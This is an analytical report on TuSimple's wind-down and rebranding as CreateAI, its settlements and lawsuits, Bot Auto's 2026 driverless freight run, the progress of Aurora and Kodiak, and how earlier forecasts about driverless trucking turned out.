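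TuSimple was still running its trucks in June 2023, when it sent one through traffic in Shanghai with nobody on board. FreightWaves put the trip at 39 miles. But on 4 December 2023, the company announced that it was winding down its US self-driving business, selling its American assets and moving its focus to the Asia-Pacific. It auctioned off its US trucks. On 17 January 2024, it announced that it would take its shares off the Nasdaq and end its registration with the SEC.

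Another dispute with the government began during the exit. In November 2023, TuSimple shipped Nvidia A100 chips, which are used to train AI models, to its subsidiary in Australia. The United States restricts exports of these chips to China. TuSimple said it had told a trade law firm that the chips were for its own use in Australia, and that the firm had confirmed it could send them there without a license. US Customs seized the chips. Customs rejected the company's petition in February 2025, and TuSimple, by then renamed CreateAI, appealed that April. In March 2026, it reported no further developments.

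TuSimple had so little to sell because its technology was unfinished. In May 2022 it delayed its planned truck deliveries by a year, to 2025, and it never removed the escort vehicles or hauled freight for a customer without a driver in the United States. But the unfinished technology doesn't explain why TuSimple left the United States and stayed in China. Its trucks weren't a finished product in China either, and federal investigators had ended their crash investigation without taking the trucks off American roads.

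Cost is a stronger explanation, because TuSimple had almost no revenue and could hardly keep paying for large engineering operations on two continents. It used $266 million in cash on operations in 2023 but still had about $720 million in net assets at the end of the year, so it could probably have paid for a smaller US program for several more years. Cost pushed it to give up one of the two businesses, and the board had considered selling each of them at different times.

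The choice of country seems to have had more to do with governance. The security agreement restricted sharing technology between the two operations, and the founder who now controlled the votes was in Beijing. In April 2023, according to Fioravanti, Lu was considering delisting as a first step toward easing pressure from CFIUS. Lu and Chen later cited regulatory scrutiny as a reason for changing the company's business. They had an interest in blaming regulators for problems that were partly of their own making, but Lu's messages from 2023 were private, which makes them more credible. TuSimple's losses made some retreat hard to avoid, but governance probably determined where and when it happened.

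### The settlements

TuSimple settled with CFIUS for $6 million on 17 May 2024. The settlement covered the removal of the directors and the investigation into intellectual property. The company would have owed another $2.5 million if it had failed to certify a required transfer of the restricted intellectual property, but it certified the transfer.

The shareholders' claims cost far more. Investors first sued on 31 August 2022, a few weeks after news of the crash, alleging that TuSimple had misled them about its technology. A second lawsuit, in November, concerned Hydron. A court combined the two, and in August 2024 the parties agreed to settle for $189 million. Insurance covered $15 million and the company paid the remaining $174 million, about twice what it spent on research and development that year. The settlement became final in June 2025.

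Other shareholders had filed derivative suits on TuSimple's behalf. In such suits, shareholders accuse directors, officers or others of harming a company, which normally receives any money recovered. The claims included the alleged transfer of trade secrets to Hydron. In December 2024, all the parties except Hou agreed to settle for $42.5 million, of which the company expects to receive about $30 million.

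Hou, himself a defendant, objected that the money should go directly to public shareholders, not to a company that the alleged wrongdoers still controlled. The judge approved the settlement on 23 July 2025. He ruled in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) that Hou had no standing to object, partly because Hou was suing the company's side in other cases. He added that the usual rule of paying the company should apply because "there has been no judicial determination of wrongdoing". None of the three settlements included an admission of wrongdoing.

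Hou appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in August 2025 and filed his opening brief on 3 March 2026. The company's reply was due on 1 May. The appeal was still pending when CreateAI issued its accounts in late March 2026. The $42.5 million settlement cannot become final until the courts resolve the appeal.

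## What became of TuSimple and of driverless trucking by 2026

After leaving the United States, TuSimple stopped running trucks. Its former chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, started a new driverless truck company in Houston. Two competitors, Aurora and Kodiak, kept working on Texas freight routes.

### From trucks to video games

On 14 August 2024, TuSimple announced that it would use generative AI to make video games and animation, and on 11 December it renamed itself CreateAI. Management said the new business would draw on the company's existing technology. That is plausible for its AI engineers and computing equipment, but much less so for its road maps and truck hardware. The company has since built a motion capture studio of more than 2,000 square meters and ordered development work on two games, Heroes of Jin Yong and Three-Body Problem.

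On 30 July 2024, two weeks before the announcement, the company received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a shareholder. The letter alleged that managers had moved resources into animation without telling the board, that self-dealing might explain the change, and that assets had gone to China for non-business purposes. CreateAI reports that outside lawyers and its audit committee investigated and found the concerns "unfounded". Mo Chen controlled most of the votes that elect the board, so the investigation was not fully independent.

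In February 2025, an investment fund called Camac Fund sued Chen, chief executive Cheng Lu, Charles Chao, Sina and several directors on the company's behalf. Camac alleged that the defendants had wasted corporate assets on animation and games, made deals with related parties and misrepresented the company's strategy. It also asked the court to stop CreateAI from sending more than $1 million a month abroad. The court refused on 28 April 2025, but the lawsuit continued.

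The accounts list several deals with related parties. In 2025, CreateAI recognized $3.5 million in production fees to Beijing Kunxun, which became a related party that June, and paid smaller sums to a game company it partly owns. It also sublet office space to a Sina affiliate. These amounts are small compared with the year's operating expenses of $118 million, although the list covers only the parties that CreateAI counts as related. Camac's larger complaint is about the change of business, and Delaware courts usually leave such decisions to directors unless the directors have a conflict of interest.

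### How Chen kept Hou's votes

Shareholders who disliked the new business had little chance of voting it down. On 9 November 2022, when the founders were preparing to remove the independent directors, Hou signed two documents giving Chen power over the votes of his shares. One was a proxy that let Chen vote them for two years. The other was the voting agreement, which let Chen direct how they were voted and could end only if both men agreed.

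Hou argued that the voting agreement had also expired after two years. He sued on 22 November 2024, four weeks before the company's annual meeting. Hou's shares carried about 29.7 percent of the votes and Chen's about 27 percent, so the agreement gave Chen a majority.

As fallback arguments, Hou claimed that the agreement contained a mistake, that he had received nothing in return for signing it, and that Chen had induced him to sign by fraud. He also accused Chen's lawyers of ethical violations. Fioravanti, the Delaware judge, rejected all these arguments on 31 October 2025. He found the termination clause unambiguous and generally gave more weight to messages from the time than to later testimony. Hou did not appeal in time. He still owns the shares, but Chen can direct their votes until Chen chooses to end the agreement.

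### CreateAI's finances

CreateAI had $96,000 in revenue in 2025, all from online AI generation services that cost $1.2 million to provide. Its net loss fell from $354.3 million in 2024 to $88.2 million in 2025, but the 2024 loss included $174 million for the shareholder settlement. The 2025 result also benefited from $16 million from asset sales and a payment from a former business partner.

The company also returned $132.8 million to shareholders, or about 55 cents a share. It ended 2025 with $143 million in cash and short-term investments. Its operations used about $83 million of cash that year, excluding the settlement payment. At that rate, the money would last about 20 months. The game development contracts, signed in November 2025, were worth $76.5 million, more than half of the $143 million. CreateAI had paid $23 million of this before it renegotiated the payment terms, and it expected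 to get that money back by the end of March 2026.

CreateAI says it remains committed to automated driving, but through partnerships and licensing instead of its own trucks. This work produced no revenue in 2024 or 2025.

### Bot Auto's driverless runs

Hou founded Bot Auto in 2023. Around two years later, one of its trucks made the company's first run with nobody on board, driving between two freight hubs in Houston at sunset. FreightWaves' *One small step for Bot Auto, one giant leap for autonomous trucking* reported that the company called it a validation, not a commercial launch. The truck handled a stoplight, a disabled vehicle, a car that cut in front of it and an RV that drifted into its lane, according to FleetOwner's *Bot Auto completes first Level 4 autonomous truck run in Texas*. Bot Auto planned to haul its first driverless load to San Antonio, but the first one went to Dallas.

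The truck made that trip on 29 April 2026, leaving northeast Houston at 1:16 a.m. and reaching Hutchins, just south of Dallas, at 4:57 a.m. It covered 231 miles at an average of about 63 mph, with no safety driver, observer or remote driver. CCJ's *No driver, no remote pilot, no problem* reported that the truck was hauling home products and weighed around 75,000 pounds in all. The freight broker Ryan Transportation had booked the load for a customer who had trouble finding reliable overnight service.

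FreightWaves' *Houston, We Have Liftoff* (2026) does not mention a police escort or survey vehicle. Industry analyst Grayson Brulte filmed the operation from pickup to delivery, so he presumably followed the truck. The 231-mile run was nearly three times as long as TuSimple's and carried paid freight, which TuSimple never did without a driver in the United States. It is similarly weak evidence of safety, because by the 3/*n* rule, 231 miles without a failure only put an upper bound on the failure rate of one every 77 miles.

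Hou said that Bot Auto was "making money on every mile". The company put its cost at $1.89 a mile without a driver and $3.78 with one, compared with an industry average of $2.26. But Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of $8.60 a mile for an autonomous truck today, falling to as little as $2 by 2035.

The two estimates probably count different costs. Bot Auto had 12 tractors and 80 employees. If each tractor drove 100,000 miles a year, $1.89 a mile would come to about $2.3 million, or $28,000 per employee, before paying for any trucks or fuel. Bot Auto's figure must therefore leave out most of the cost of developing the system. It may be a fair estimate of the cost of one more trip, but it doesn't show that the company makes a profit. The comparison with Bot Auto's own human-driven trucks also implies, oddly, that having a person on board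 costs about $119 an hour.

Bot Auto had raised only $40 million by then, while TuSimple had lost $1.61 billion by the end of 2022. The difference may be because AI methods had improved and Hou knew what to avoid. CreateAI attributes it to Hou taking its technology.

### The lawsuits against Bot Auto

In October 2024, the company, then called TuSimple, accused Hou and Bot Auto of misappropriating trade secrets. According to Transport Topics' *Former TuSimple CEO Hou Scores Legal Victory Against Company*, the alleged secrets covered sensors and perception, decision-making and automatic safety technology. CreateAI asked for a temporary injunction, which Judge Sofia Adrogué of the Texas Business Court refused on 28 December. A Texas appeals court upheld her decision on 15 September 2026.

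Much of the appeal concerned how the two companies train software to recognize what is on the road. TuSimple used several convolutional neural networks, a type of image recognition software. Training them required workers to label objects and hazards by hand in images from thousands of miles of driving, using a detailed system of categories. Bot Auto used one transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and trained it largely on unlabeled data.

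Brown (2026) explains in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* that the court found evidence that CreateAI's labeling system was of little use to Bot Auto. Both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes, but that did not show that Bot Auto had copied CreateAI's much larger system. CreateAI's former chief executive, now at Bot Auto, testified that the older material was "intrinsically incompatible" with a transformer. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the two designs do differ.

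The other claims had separate problems. CreateAI had shown investors the types and positions of its sensors in 2022, so the layout was hardly secret. 600 Commerce (2026), a blog on Texas business appeals, quotes the court's view that "[r]edundancy itself is not a trade secret". Identical steering requirements would not prove copying either, because a requirement sets a standard without specifying how to meet it.

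An injunction also requires harm that money cannot repair. According to The Texas Lawbook, CreateAI's lawyer told the appeals court that this was the "easiest irreparable harm showing I have ever had to make" because without an injunction nothing would stop Bot Auto from passing the secrets on. But CreateAI no longer did business in the United States and was not losing American freight customers to Bot Auto. The court doubted that CreateAI had shown any harm that a reasonable royalty could not compensate for.

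The appeals judges decided only whether Adrogué had abused her discretion on a preliminary record, not whether Bot Auto had taken trade secrets. In February 2026, the Business Court had denied Bot Auto's request to end the case without a trial and then set the trial for 19 October. The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* (2026) lists no opinion in the case between mid-August and 19 November. A case can end in a jury verdict or a settlement without an opinion, so the list does not show whether the trial went ahead.

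CreateAI is also suing Bot Auto for patent infringement in federal court. In this case it has to prove only that Bot Auto's system does what the patents cover, not that Hou took anything. On 18 February 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case.

If the appeals court's reading of the evidence holds up, TuSimple's software from the 2021 Tucson-to-Phoenix run contributed little directly to the software that drove from Houston to Dallas in 2026. Hou's experience may have contributed much more, but an engineer's general experience is not legally a former employer's trade secret.

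### Aurora and Kodiak

Aurora has gone further than Bot Auto in turning driverless runs into a regular service. In spring 2025, it began hauling paid freight between Dallas and Houston with no human driving, and later added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Within weeks of the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked Aurora to put a person in the driver's seat of its trucks, and Aurora agreed. Aurora called this person an observer and said the system still did all the driving.

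Miles driven without incident with an observer aboard, like TuSimple's miles with safety drivers, are weaker evidence of how a truck would perform with no one aboard, unless the company also publishes how often observers stepped in.

In July 2026, Aurora launched its second-generation driverless trucks (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). They are International LTs, the model TuSimple had used. Paccar does not make this model, so its request did not apply. The engineering company Roush is installing Aurora's equipment in them and aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

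*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) put Aurora's total at 440,000 miles as of June. These are presumably driverless miles, because Aurora had driven millions more with safety drivers. The total is about 550 times TuSimple's driver-out total. Even if there were no fatal crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate would be one every 147,000 miles, still far above the human rate of roughly one every 100 million.

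The business is also at an early stage. CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of Aurora's results, reports that the company lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026. At $2 a mile, that revenue would equal a million miles in three months, more than twice Aurora's driverless total to date, so trucks with safety drivers on board probably earned much of it.

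Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, earning about $80 million a year. That is $400,000 a truck, or 200,000 miles a year at $2 a mile. Each truck would need to average about 550 miles a day over the whole year, roughly twice the usual average for a solo long-haul driver. The fleet would drive 40 million miles a year, so it would take seven and a half years to reach the 300 million miles needed to show, from fatal crashes alone, that it was as safe as human drivers.

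Aurora intends to move customers to a subscription from 2027, at more than 85 cents a mile. Customers would buy and manage the trucks, and Aurora would supply the automated driving system. The carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026 to put 500 Aurora trucks into service in 2027 and 2028. Paxton calls this an agreement to purchase, but a memorandum is usually less binding than an order.

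Kodiak started on private roads in West Texas, where its driverless trucks haul sand to oil wells. Speeds there are lower and there is little other traffic, so the trucks avoid the main difficulties of highway driving. Still, this is more than a demonstration, because customers pay for the service and no one is in the cab. Kodiak planned to remove the observer from its trucks between Dallas and Houston by the end of 2026. According to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026), its founder was talking in October about giving priority to highway work, and Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas.

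### Safety cases and TuSimple's preparation

Aurora and Kodiak base the decision to remove the driver on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides one main claim into smaller ones until each can be tested. Aurora's main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads. Aurora divides this into five claims: that the vehicles drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and come from a trustworthy organization. The evidence includes simulations, track tests, deliberately introduced faults and road miles.

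A safety case covers stated operating conditions, so Kodiak's case for oil field roads does not automatically apply to interstates, where its trucks drive faster and among other traffic.

TuSimple did much of the same work before its first driver-out run and referred to its own safety case. But it prepared for a run with an escort, and the safety argument for that run would not have covered a truck without one. The April 2022 crash exposed another gap, because a thorough safety case should have identified and ruled out the danger of the truck executing an old command.

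The newer companies' approach has some of the same weaknesses. Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence, and the company decides when the case is complete. A safety case is still better than a mileage target alone, because critics can point to specific claims that lack support.

### Scoring the forecasts

The earlier forecasts were about three different things: a demonstration, which takes one successful trip; a paid service, which has to repeat the trip for customers; and the replacement of truck drivers, which requires machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

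| Forecast | Type | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TuSimple: driver-out pilot in late 2021 | Demonstration | Met |
| Otto: fleets of self-driving trucks by early 2017 | Paid service | Missed |
| Starsky: 25 driverless trucks by 2020 | Paid service | Missed; the company closed in March 2020 |
| TuSimple and Navistar: factory-built trucks in 2024 or 2025 | Product for sale | Missed; TuSimple left the US market first |
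| Plus: everything needed for large-scale use ready around 2024 | Paid service | Missed; highway service began in 2025 and is still small |
| AI researchers: even chance of automating truck driving by 2027 | Occupation | Open |

TuSimple met its demonstration target partly because it controlled almost everything about the trip, including the route, the hour and the escort. It could not control the cost of reliable hardware or how long it would take to remove the escort, and it missed its targets for freight and products. If Otto meant trucks with no human driving, its date was about eight years too early. Plus came closest, perhaps because it had listed what a product would need beyond a successful demonstration.

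The researchers' forecast is harder to score because it was a probability. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way, so this one event can't show whether the researchers were good forecasters. The median respondent also gave a 10 percent chance that the event would happen by 2021. It didn't, so that forecast scores 0.01, slightly worse than a forecast of zero would have scored.

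Driverless trucks do not yet meet the survey's definition. Aurora has logged too few miles to show that driverless trucks are safer than human drivers, and estimates of their cost differ by more than a factor of four. Bot Auto's load to Dallas traveled between two truck parking sites near the interstate, so the trip did not test city deliveries or loading docks.
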